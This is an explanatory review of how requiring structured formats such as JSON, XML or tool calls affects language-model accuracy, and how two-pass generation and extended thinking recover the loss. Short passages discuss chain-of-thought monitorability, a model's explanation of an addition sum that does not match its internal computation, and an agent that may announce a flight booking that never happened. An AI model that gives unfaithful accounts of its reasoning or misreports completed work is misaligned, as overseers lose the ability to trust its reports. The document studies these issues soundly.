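# What structured, inspectable reasoning formats cost AI models in task performance, and how much of the loss can be recovered

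## What it means to impose structure on a trace, and how the cost is measured

Developers who connect a large language model to other software usually need its output in a fixed form, because a booking system or a database cannot work with free prose. People who check a model's work often want a fixed form too, so that they can find each step. Researchers have repeatedly found that models answer some questions less accurately in a fixed form than when they write freely. They disagree about how large the loss is, where it comes from and how much of it developers can recover, partly because they measure different things under similar names.

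A trace is everything a model or agent writes between receiving a task and finishing it, including reasoning, tool calls, intermediate results and the answer. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a search engine or a calendar and reading what they return before it continues. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trace", "transcript" and "trajectory" to mean the complete record of one attempt at a task. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace similarly, as an end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. Neither definition covers what happened in the world as a result. Anthropic points out that an agent can end its trace by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the test of success is whether the reservation exists in the database.

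### The same question in three formats

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested small language models on two-step arithmetic questions of the following kind (the numbers here are made up). A box holds 7 red balls and 5 blue balls. Sam adds 4 red balls and removes 3 blue ones. How many balls are left? In free text, a model might write:

> The box starts with 7 + 5 = 12 balls. Adding 4 makes 16. Removing 3 leaves 13. The answer is 13.

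Everything before the last sentence is a chain of thought, the part of the trace in which the model reasons in text before it answers. The same content fits into JSON, a common text format that consists of named fields and their values:

```json
{
  "steps": ["7 + 5 = 12", "12 + 4 = 16", "16 - 3 = 13"],
  "answer": 13
}
```

A schema is a formal description of the fields and types that an output must contain. The schema for this object would require a list of strings under "steps" and a whole number under "answer". A tool call goes a step further. It is a structured request that the model writes for other software to carry out, with the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it:

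```json
{
  "tool": "submit_answer",
  "arguments": {"answer": 13}
}
```

In an agent, a tool carries out a task, which is more useful than only collecting an answer. Ray's calendar tool, for instance, takes a title, date, start time, duration in minutes, attendee and topic, and its schema requires the duration to be a whole number of at least 1.

All three versions give 13, but the text before the answer differs. This matters because the model chooses each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far, including its own output. In the free-text version, the running total of 16 is already written when the model reaches the last step, so only one subtraction remains. In the tool call, the model must produce 13 directly from the question unless it has reasoned beforehand. A format that shortens the text before the answer, or moves it after the answer, can therefore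 change the answer.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared roughly 110,000 pairs of responses to the same questions. The structured response was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median change was a reduction of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction, but this correlation does not prove that the missing text caused the errors. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a more drastic case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini attempted 100 hard competition problems in mathematics. The model solved 60% when it could reason step by step. When the interface forced it to reply with a tool call, it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them, and solved 10%.

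Reordering can happen by accident. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs*, Claude writes a schema's required fields first and its optional fields afterwards, whatever order the developer listed them in. If a developer puts an optional "steps" field before a required "answer" field, Claude will still write the answer first, and the steps will come too late to inform it.

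Many recent models can avoid the problem with extended thinking, a separate reasoning phase before the visible output. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude uses this phase to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop what fails. The schema does not apply during this phase, so the model can reason freely and still finish with valid JSON. On Claude models that allow forced tool calls, forcing one removes the phase because the response then starts with the call. Some of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, do not support forced calls.

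### Where the format enters

The simplest way to impose structure is to ask for it in the prompt. The developer describes the format, perhaps with the schema and a few examples, but the model may not follow it.

Another way to impose structure is constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a given grammar or schema. If the schema requires a whole number in the "answer" field, the model can write a digit there but not a letter. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* applies the same technique to the arguments of tool calls. Constrained decoding controls the form of the output but does not check whether the content is correct, so the model can still write 31 when the right answer is 13.

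Developers can also impose structure during training, by rewarding a model for outputs in the desired form or by fine-tuning it on examples. Training a model on another model's outputs or traces is called distillation. Training a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify can reduce its accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax.

Commercial products combine these methods. When a developer turns on structured outputs for Claude, Anthropic compiles the schema into a grammar that restricts the tokens, and also adds an instruction to the prompt explaining the expected format. Turning the feature on and off therefore measures the two effects together. Lee and colleagues separated them by running the same format-requesting prompt with and without the token restriction. Nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of training in this way. Lee and colleagues found that some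 commercial models lost little or nothing under format requirements, but they could not tell whether the reason was deliberate training on structured output, other training, or scale.

### Four kinds of inspectability

People who ask for an "inspectable" trace may want a program to parse it, a person to follow it, a checker to verify it, or the text to reflect what produced the answer. A trace can have one of these properties without another.

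Parsing is the easiest to test, because a validator either accepts the output or rejects it, but it is also the weakest guarantee. In one of Ray's examples, a user asked for a 30-minute meeting, and the model, under a hard schema, produced a valid object with the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. Calendar software would have accepted it. An output like this, which satisfies the schema but contains an incorrect answer or argument, is called valid but wrong.

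Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. The instructions to graders in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separate it from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Reasoning that is confused or goes down a wrong path still counts as legible if a human can follow it. A chain of thought in a different language from the prompt can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence of legibility, but they define the term differently and also measure faithfulness in different ways, so their figures may not be directly comparable.

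Verification depends on the checker as much as on the trace. A few lines of code can check the arithmetic about the balls, but security analysis is harder to check. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a jury of three language models to grade another model's explanations of software vulnerabilities. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, yet it assigned the right grade in only 42% of cases for the main model tested. Labelling every explanation correct would have scored 53%. All three judges accepted one explanation that described an impossible mechanism for a memory error. Two human annotators agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either, so the explanations could be checked, but this jury was not good enough to do it.

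Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Reading the trace alone cannot establish it, because that computation happens inside the model. Li and colleagues use a strict definition, which requires that the model's internal activations encode the content of a step and that this encoding help cause the output.

An addition sum shows how far apart these properties can lie. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Suppose a developer had requested that explanation as JSON (the object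 is invented, the explanation is not):

```json
{
  "steps": ["6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1", "3 + 5 + 1 = 9"],
  "answer": 95
}
```

This explanation does not describe how the model got the answer, even though a program can parse it, a child can follow it, and a calculator will confirm every line. The model gave it after answering. If the model had written the carrying steps first, the answer could have depended on them, and they might have been faithful. The researchers also warn that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

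It also matters which text the reader sees. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw reasoning from a processed summary of it and from the explanation shown to the user, and they note that a summary can omit the hedging and backtracking a monitor would need. Anthropic never gives customers Claude's raw reasoning. It returns a summary written by a different model, and for many Claude models it returns no thinking text unless the developer opts in. Developers can't reliably get around this by adding a field for step-by-step reasoning to the schema, because Claude may refuse such a request.

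### Two formulas

Most of the measurements start from a free-form baseline: the same model on the same tasks, with no format requested or enforced. Lee and colleagues define the format tax as the difference between that baseline and performance under the required format:

> format tax = free-form accuracy − accuracy under the format

The unit is the percentage point, and a negative result means that the format helped. The recovery rate, in the form Fan uses, is the share of the lost accuracy that a repair wins back:

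> recovery rate = (repaired accuracy − accuracy under the format) ÷ (free-form accuracy − accuracy under the format)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in free text and 60 in JSON, so the format tax is 20 points. With two-pass generation, in which the model solves the task in free text and then converts the result to JSON, it gets 75 right. The recovery rate is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 75%, and 5 points remain lost. The recovery rate becomes erratic when the tax is small. If the tax were 2 points, one more correct answer would change the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

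Not every published "tax" follows this definition. Ray measures the loss from a baseline whose prompt already asks for JSON, so the result excludes any loss caused by that request. Ray also sets negative values to zero and reports improvements separately. Suppose a format lowers the score by 10 points on one task and raises it by 10 on another. The average format tax is zero, but the average of Ray's clipped values is 5.

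The definition of a correct answer can matter even more. When the prompt asked for JSON, Ray's small models gave the right number on 32.2% of the two-step arithmetic questions, but gave it in a form the software could use on only 3.3%. A hard schema that allowed only the answer brought both figures to 5.3%. The schema therefore lowered accuracy by about 27 points if every right number counts, but raised it by 2 points if the software must also be able to use the answer.

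### Same questions, fair conditions

Because questions vary in difficulty, a sound comparison gives the model the same ones under both conditions. In the invented example, the drop from 80 to 60 could mean that 20 right answers became wrong and none became right, or that 30 became wrong and 10 became right. Questions with the same result both times don't contribute to the difference, so McNemar's test, which both Lee and colleagues and Fan use, counts only those that changed. It tests whether the split between losses and gains is more lopsided than chance would produce. With b questions lost and c gained, its usual statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c). For 30 lost and 10 gained, that gives 10, well above the conventional 5% threshold of 3.84.

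Pairing does not remove every distortion, such as differences in prompt length. Fan's JSON instruction was 1,774 characters long and the plain one was 82, so the longer, more detailed request might itself have lowered the JSON score. As a control, Fan wrote a 1,280-character prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the plain prompt, 80.7% with the long prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. By this comparison, about 8 points of the loss came from the detailed instructions and 28 from the format.

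Truncation, rather than worse reasoning, accounts for most of those 28 points. Fan had capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit the cap, nearly all of them with wrong or missing answers as a result. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the JSON score rose to 84.0%, less than 5 points below the plain prompt. GPT-4o-mini's JSON responses had all fit under the original cap, and a higher cap barely changed its score.

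Parsing failures can also be mistaken for bad reasoning. Lee and colleagues first scored a set of competition mathematics problems with a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the key. The program marked "10%" wrong where the key had "10", and it missed correct answers more often in structured responses than in free text. When they instead used a language model to judge whether answers were mathematically equivalent, the average measured accuracy loss from structure on those problems fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

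The last distortion tends to make repairs look more effective than they are. Two-pass generation calls the model twice and roughly doubles the tokens, and extended thinking also adds computation, so a fair baseline should get the same extra computation. Lee and colleagues do this for thinking, comparing formatted answers with free-form answers from the same model with thinking switched on. But their two-pass tests don't give the free-form baseline a second call, and in those tests one small open model, Qwen3-8B, scored about 7 points above its own free-form result on graduate-level science questions. Converting an answer to another format should not make it more correct, so the second call probably did more than convert. The wording of a repair can also raise scores. Fan's prompt for reasoning first and formatting later lifted GPT-4o to 58.3%, against 53.0% with the plain free-form prompt,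 a recovery rate of more than 100%. Fan's explanation is that the explicit two-phase instructions helped the model solve the problems, separately from any effect of delaying the formatting.

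## JSON answers to reasoning questions: the 2024 study and the dispute over it

Prompt wording was also central to the first big argument about output formats. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that several models reasoned much worse when they had to answer in JSON. Those models are now generations old, and their scores are no guide to how current ones perform. The study still matters because later researchers reused its tasks and prompts, and because the dispute over it separated several causes that the original comparison had mixed together.

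### Three degrees of restriction

Tam and colleagues compared free text with three ways of getting structured output. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting in OpenAI's and Google's interfaces and some open-source software that makes the model return valid JSON. The researchers assumed it used constrained decoding. A looser method described the format in the prompt without enforcing it. They tried this with JSON and with XML and YAML, two other text formats built from named fields. The loosest was two-pass generation. All three produced output with just two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

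Three of the tasks tested reasoning. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. In Last Letter Concatenation, the model joins the last letters of four names into one string. In Shuffled Objects, it works out who ends up with what after a series of swaps. Four more tasks tested classification, including DDXPlus, in which the model reads a patient's profile and picks one of 49 diseases. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Because small changes in wording can change scores a lot, the researchers averaged over nine prompts, combining three descriptions of each task with three of each format.

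Two-pass generation barely reduced most models' performance, because the answer came from the same free text as before. The other two methods reduced it more.

### Where GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.6% in free text and 49.3% in JSON, a drop of 27.3 points. The prompts for the JSON answers described the schema, but nothing enforced it. The model scored even lower in JSON mode.

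| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON, schema in prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally do more harm to reasoning, but their results vary by model. Llama 3 8B scored higher in JSON mode than with a schema in the prompt. Gemini's score didn't drop with the schema but fell by about 41 points in JSON mode. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only about 2 points when the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, so the braces and quotation marks can't have been the main problem. The schema also made the model more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its score across the nine prompts was 2.8 points in free text and 12.0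 in JSON.

Claude 3 Haiku lost 63.1 points on GSM8K when answering in JSON, mostly because of syntax errors. About 60% of its JSON responses failed to parse, and a second call that only repaired the syntax recovered 44.8 of those points (71%). Syntax errors do not explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss, because only 0.13% of its JSON responses failed to parse.

An example in Tam and colleagues' paper suggests another cause. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. In free text, GPT-3.5 Turbo calculated $400 of regular pay and $60 of overtime, and correctly answered 460. In JSON, it filled in the reasoning field first, as the prompt asked, but wrote only a plan to calculate the regular pay and the overtime and add them. It wrote down neither amount and answered 490. One example can't show how often this happened, but it fits the shortening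 of responses that Lee and colleagues later measured.

The free-text score also depended on how the answers were extracted. Tam and colleagues used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the final answer in each response. When they looked instead for a number directly after the words "The final answer is", GPT-3.5 Turbo's free-text accuracy fell from 75.5% to 43.7%, below its 49.3% in JSON. A more forgiving search pattern would have caught more of the right answers, but the gap shows how much of the 27-point loss depended on having a capable model read the free text. The small models Ray tested later showed the same gap between reaching the right number and giving it in a usable form.

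### Answering first and reasoning afterwards

The worst scores came from Last Letter Concatenation in JSON mode. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 1.8% right, against 25.2% with a schema in the prompt and 56.7% in free text. The researchers found that all of its JSON-mode responses put the answer field before the reasoning field.

Take the names Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen, for which the right answer is "nrdn". With the reasoning first, a response might look like this (both objects are invented):

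```json
{
  "reason": "Ian ends in n, Peter in r, Bernard in d, Stephen in n.",
  "answer": "nrdn"
}
```

With the fields the other way round, the model has to answer before it has written down any of the letters, and it might get the string wrong:

```json
{
  "answer": "nren",
  "reason": "Ian ends in n, Peter in r, Bernard in d, Stephen in n."
}
```

Most software looks up fields by name and would treat the two objects alike, so the order is easy to miss. If such software rearranges the fields, a reader could also mistake reasoning written after the answer for the reasoning that led to it.

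The 100% figure covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo on this one task. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.7% and Llama 3 8B scored 7.6% under the same conditions. These low scores suggest the same fault but don't establish it. Tam and colleagues do, however, blame field order for the drop in JSON mode on reasoning tasks generally.

The study also tested a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, with OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature, which enforces a schema supplied by the developer. This is stricter than JSON mode, yet the model did better with it on all three reasoning tasks, an exception to the study's own rule that stricter formats give worse results. On Last Letter Concatenation, the model scored 86.1% with the enforced schema, 76.0% in JSON mode and 83.1% in free text. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7%, 87.0% and 94.6% respectively. Field order may well account for part of the improvement over JSON mode, but the experiment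 did not isolate its effect.

### The tasks that JSON improved

On DDXPlus, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right disease in 41.6% of cases in free text, 60.3% with a JSON schema in the prompt and 84.9% in JSON mode. All five models improved by 11 to 30 points on this task when the prompt asked for JSON. On other classification tasks, scores for sorting financial texts moved by less than 3 points, but Llama 3 8B's score for identifying types of stereotype fell from 65.3% to 39.5%.

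Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps by narrowing the choice of answers, while free text leaves room for distraction and for errors in extracting the answer. Narrowing can explain only part of the gain. Valid JSON can hold any string, so it narrows the choice only if the schema lists the permitted diseases, and prompts alone improved results without any narrowing. Scores also rose on tasks other than classification. Gemini rose from 65.4% to 77.0% on Last Letter Concatenation when the prompt asked for JSON, and Claude 3 Haiku from 36.6% to 49.3% on Shuffled Objects.

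### The reply from the makers of Outlines

On 20 November 2024, .txt, the company behind the open-source constrained decoding library Outlines, published a rebuttal on its blog. The company had a commercial interest in the dispute, because fewer developers would want constrained decoding if it made models reason badly. Rémi Louf, its co-founder and chief executive, also co-maintains Outlines, according to AI Engineer's *Making model outputs dependable with structured generation*.

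In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt first objected to the prompts. The free-text prompts described the task and the expected form of the answer. A recorded JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter Concatenation told Llama 3 8B only that it must use "the tool", without identifying the tool or mentioning JSON or the fields. Software for tool calls often supplies the tool's definition separately, so the recorded prompt may not be everything the model received. Even so, comparing that prompt with one that fully describes the output measures more than the effect of the format.

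This objection is strongest against the JSON-mode results. It explains GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall to 49.3% much less well, because those prompts specified the JSON fields much as the free-text prompts specified their layout. Kurt did not rerun GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Kurt next challenged the use of a second model to read the answers. Kurt took recorded free-text responses from Llama 3 8B on Last Letter Concatenation and scored them in three ways. A strict search pattern found 35% correct, Claude 3 Haiku 57%, and a set of looser patterns 61%. Kurt wrote the looser patterns, which accepted answers such as "e-S-S-E", after looking at the responses that the strict pattern had missed, so their small lead over Claude is expected. The difference between 35% and 57% is more informative, because only the scoring method changed.

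Kurt also objected that Tam and colleagues had treated JSON mode as if it were constrained decoding. According to Kurt, JSON mode is a product of fine-tuning and guarantees nothing about the values returned. The confusion persisted in *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026). One of its tables labels scores for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B as "Constrained", but they match, standard deviations included, the scores that Tam and colleagues had obtained just by asking for JSON in the prompt.

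Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. For Last Letter Concatenation, the new JSON prompt described the fields, used the chat format that the model expected and included a worked example with four names. (The example in the original one-name-list prompt had only two names, although every question had four.) Accuracy with enforcement was higher on each task:

| Llama 3 8B, Kurt's rerun | Not enforced | Enforced |
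|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

Both scores in the Last Letter row come from the same JSON prompt, 77% with enforcement on and 73% with it off, although the summary of the rerun presents them as structured against unstructured output. Free text, with its own improved prompt, scored 66%. Comparing that with the 77% would repeat the mistake Kurt had complained of, since the two prompts differed in more than the format. The rerun shows that enforcing a format did no harm once the prompt had asked for it properly, whereas Tam and colleagues had mostly asked whether requesting the format did harm.

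The gains were also small. On the 150 Last Letter questions, 4 points is about six answers. Kurt's schema required exactly four letters, which gave the model a hint about the answer. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, later found five wrong entries in the answer key, all involving double names such as Juan Pablo, where the key skipped a letter. A model that read Juan and Pablo as two names would produce five letters and be marked wrong, while a four-letter limit might push it back to the faulty answer, which was scored as correct.

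In January 2025, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) partially replicated Kurt's test in *JSONSchemaBench*, running the same prompts on Llama 3.1 8B with four constrained-decoding libraries. On GSM8K, the model scored 80.1% without enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it. No library lowered the score on any of the three tasks. The Guidance library scored highest on all three, but the researchers released the benchmark through Guidance's GitHub account, so like Kurt, they had an interest in the result. Both tests compared enforced JSON with unenforced JSON and did not include free text.

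### Forty-three findings of no effect

Yuan and colleagues at American Express revisited the comparison with free text, using prompts they tried to make equivalent. They took one request, for reasoning steps followed by a final answer, and converted it into JSON, XML and YAML templates. They mainly tested GPT-4o, on eight tasks that included the three from the 2024 study. In the final version, published in March 2026, their main finding was that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

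The method assumes that the output format and the instruction might each affect whether an answer is correct. To vary the instruction, the researchers told the model to act as a suitable expert, such as a mathematics teacher, or as a chef, detective, judge or artist. For each role, they used McNemar's test to compare free text with one structured format on the same questions. They combined the five results into a single p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if format had no effect. The calculation accounts for the five results not being independent, since they come from the same questions. In a second set of tests, the researchers held the format fixed and compared the roles.

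The researchers use the results to assign each case to one of five causal diagrams. If neither format nor instruction has a significant effect, the diagram is "independence". If only one does, that factor is the single cause. If both do, a further test separates the last two diagrams by checking whether format and instruction are statistically associated after accounting for correctness. The diagrams classify the results, but the evidence on format comes from the paired comparisons. Because the researchers set the format themselves, a real difference in accuracy would have been causal even without a diagram.

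The figure of 48 also counts each comparison twice, because the researchers judged 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats) at two significance thresholds, 5% and 10%. Format had no significant effect in 22 of the 24 at the 5% threshold and in 21 at the 10% threshold. If format never mattered, one or two of the 24 would be expected to reach significance at the 5% threshold by chance. In the two that did, JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, but YAML raised accuracy on Last Letter Concatenation from 94.0% to 97.7%.

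How much a null result shows depends on the task. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 95.4% in free text and 95.1% in JSON, which is good evidence against losses as large as those reported in 2024. But the model found these problems easy, so a smaller loss of ability might not have lowered its score. On a set of yes-or-no questions about credit decisions, it was right only about half the time, which is close to chance and left little room for the score to fall. The most informative null result may come from a related set of 1,782 questions on whether claims about bank customers were factually supported. GPT-4o scored 69.3% in free text and 70.0% in JSON, far from both extremes and on a large sample.

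One task, on running mobile networks, had only 40 questions. Average accuracy was 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, but the difference was not significant because McNemar's test can miss a difference of that size in so small a sample. If a format makes b answers wrong under one role and puts none right, McNemar's statistic is b² ÷ b = b, which passes the significance threshold of 3.84 only when b is at least 4. With 40 questions, a loss of three answers, or 7.5 points, would therefore count as no effect. To show that a format is harmless, a study has to rule out losses big enough to matter, not just fail to find one.

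The result also did not hold for every model. On Shuffled Objects, JSON cut GPT-4.1 from 98.5% to 85.9%, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 100% in all three structured formats. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3% on GSM8K, even with questions where it failed to produce valid JSON excluded. Geng and colleagues had got 80.1% from unenforced JSON with the same model and benchmark. The studies differed in several ways, but one obvious possible explanation is that Kurt's prompts included a worked example of a JSON answer and those of Yuan and colleagues did not.

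### What the argument settled

By late 2026 there was fairly clear evidence that enforcing an output format does not itself lower average accuracy. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reran GSM8K and Last Letter Concatenation on a range of open models and found no average loss when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. They also tested separately the two constraints that Kurt's schema had combined, valid JSON and a four-letter answer. Llama 3 8B reasoned freely about the names and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON alone left its score at 53.6%, while also requiring four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case the model had correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but answered "aaday", and the length limit turned this into "aady".

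The measured effect of asking a model to reason inside JSON still varied widely. When Llama 3 8B had to put its reasoning in a JSON field, with no worked example, it scored 2.0% on Last Letter Concatenation, even with the JSON format and a four-letter answer enforced. Kurt had got 77% from the same model on the same task, with the same two constraints. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same size, did slightly better with its reasoning inside JSON (79.6%) than outside it (76.4%). The 27-point loss from 2024 therefore describes one model under one set of prompts, and neither side of the dispute produced a figure that could replace it. Replacing it required controlled comparisons across many more models, which Lee and colleagues supplied in 2026, and harder questions, which Fan used to test whether a format reduces performance more when a model has little capacity to spare.

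## Ten models and four formats: how much of the loss comes from the request itself

The argument over the 2024 results left open whether models lose accuracy because a prompt asks for a format or because software enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested the two separately on ten models. Six have open weights, which anyone can download and run, and range from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. The other four are closed models, available only through their makers' interfaces: Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 nano.

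The models answered competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), which give clues such as "the doctor lives next to the cat owner" and ask who lives in which house. They also completed writing tasks (WritingBench), and another language model graded the quality of the results.

Each model answered in free text and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with plain symbols) and LaTeX (the typesetting language of most mathematics papers). The formats put reasoning before the answer, which avoided the answer-first order that had hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on Last Letter Concatenation. For each format, the researchers wrote one kind of prompt with a formal grammar, one with two worked examples, and one with both. They ran every prompt with and without constrained decoding, and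 counted correct answers even when the markup was broken.

### What the request cost and what enforcement added

The reasoning tests compared four formats with free text on the six open models and three tasks, with and without enforcement, for 144 comparisons in all. Accuracy changed significantly in 76 of them, and 72 of those changes were losses. If formats made no difference, about seven comparisons would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. Average accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 61.5% in free text to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points.

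Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If trouble with syntax had caused the wrong answers, accuracy should have risen with validity. Enforcement could easily be worth losing 1.6 points of accuracy when software has to parse the output, because more than two in five responses were invalid without it. JSON lowered accuracy the most and Markdown the least, a difference of 2.2 points without enforcement.

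Kurt had blamed poor prompts for the 2024 losses, but the loss remained when Lee and colleagues supplied two worked examples, and also when they added the formal grammar.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With worked examples in the prompt, SmolLM3 3B lost 4.0 points on mathematics when asked for JSON and 24.2 when the decoder enforced it. Nemotron 3 Nano, given the same kind of prompt but asked for XML, lost 44.9 points on mathematics without enforcement and only 1.9 with it. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) attribute most of the loss to enforcement rather than to the request, with enforcement lowering some of their models' scores by more than 25 points.

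A request for JSON can also change answers to questions that have no right answer. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", asking for one word in plain text or in JSON. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% of the time in JSON. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean in plain text but chose it every time in JSON.

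Parikh measured how unlikely each model's answers were, given what the other models had answered. The average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits when the prompt asked for JSON, so the models' answers became more alike. Enforcing the schema lowered it by only another 0.03 bits. Most of the changes in individual models were too small to distinguish from noise, but six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, changed significantly, all towards the common answers. The experiment did not measure accuracy, but it also found that the request had a much larger effect than enforcement, this time in a much larger set of models, many of them newer and closed.

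### Three closed models, and a collapse in XML

When the format was requested but not enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing on the reasoning tasks. Grok and GPT-5.4 nano did better on the logic puzzles in a structured format than in free text. Lee and colleagues conclude that the loss is not inherent to structured output, since some models avoid it. They also warn that four closed models from three companies are too few to generalise from, and Fan uses harder questions to dispute that such models are unaffected.

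One of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, kept its accuracy when the decoder enforced JSON but lost 59 points under an XML grammar and 28 under a LaTeX one. Its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same prompt and XML grammar, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI probably optimised the newer model's structured-output training for JSON and that the skill did not carry over.

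A validator would have accepted those placeholders because the grammar allowed any text in the answer field. A developer who tested GPT-5.4 nano in JSON and then switched to XML would have seen no syntax errors indicating the change.

### Less visible reasoning

Lee and colleagues think that the request lowers accuracy by changing how much the model writes before answering, usually by shortening it. They divided their pairs of free-text and structured responses into ten groups by the change in length. For the questions that the model had answered correctly in free text, they measured how often it answered incorrectly in the structured format. This error rate was lowest where the length had barely changed, and it passed 40% both where the structured response was much shorter and where it was much longer.

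The curve looked nearly the same with and without enforcement, and it appeared in all six open models. This suggests that the request changes the model's behaviour before the decoder blocks anything.

Still, some of the curve might appear with no format at all. The researchers took one answer per question at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of tokens, so two free-text runs would also disagree on some questions. Length and correctness probably vary most on hard questions. Comparing two free-text runs would show how much of the curve comes from this randomness. Missing reasoning also can't explain the errors at the long end, where the model wrote more than before.

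Extended thinking offers a better test of the mechanism, because the model receives the same request for a format but reasons before the format applies. If the request were distracting the model from the problem, the thinking should suffer too. Instead, questions that drew long thinking in free text also drew long thinking in the structured formats, with a correlation of 0.72 across more than 28,000 pairs. At most 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned the format. (Even in free text, words such as "structure" turned up in nearly 1%.)

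With thinking on for both free-text and formatted answers, most of the loss from formatting disappeared. Lee and colleagues averaged the effect of format for each of the six open models on each of the three reasoning tasks. In 14 of the 18 averages, the formatted score was within 2 points of the free-text score. The largest loss was 3 points and the largest gain was 8.

### Solving first and formatting afterwards

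The other repair was two-pass generation. The first call didn't mention a format, and the second formatted the answer with thinking switched off. The table shows how much each open model's score changed from free text when it formatted its answer in one pass and in two, both without thinking. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over all formats and prompts, with and without enforcement.

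| Model | Science, one pass | Science, two passes | Maths, one pass | Maths, two passes | Puzzles, one pass | Puzzles, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

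Lee and colleagues compared both repairs with one-pass formatted answers on 72 combinations of model, task and format. Two-pass generation significantly improved 42 and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Thinking improved 43 and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

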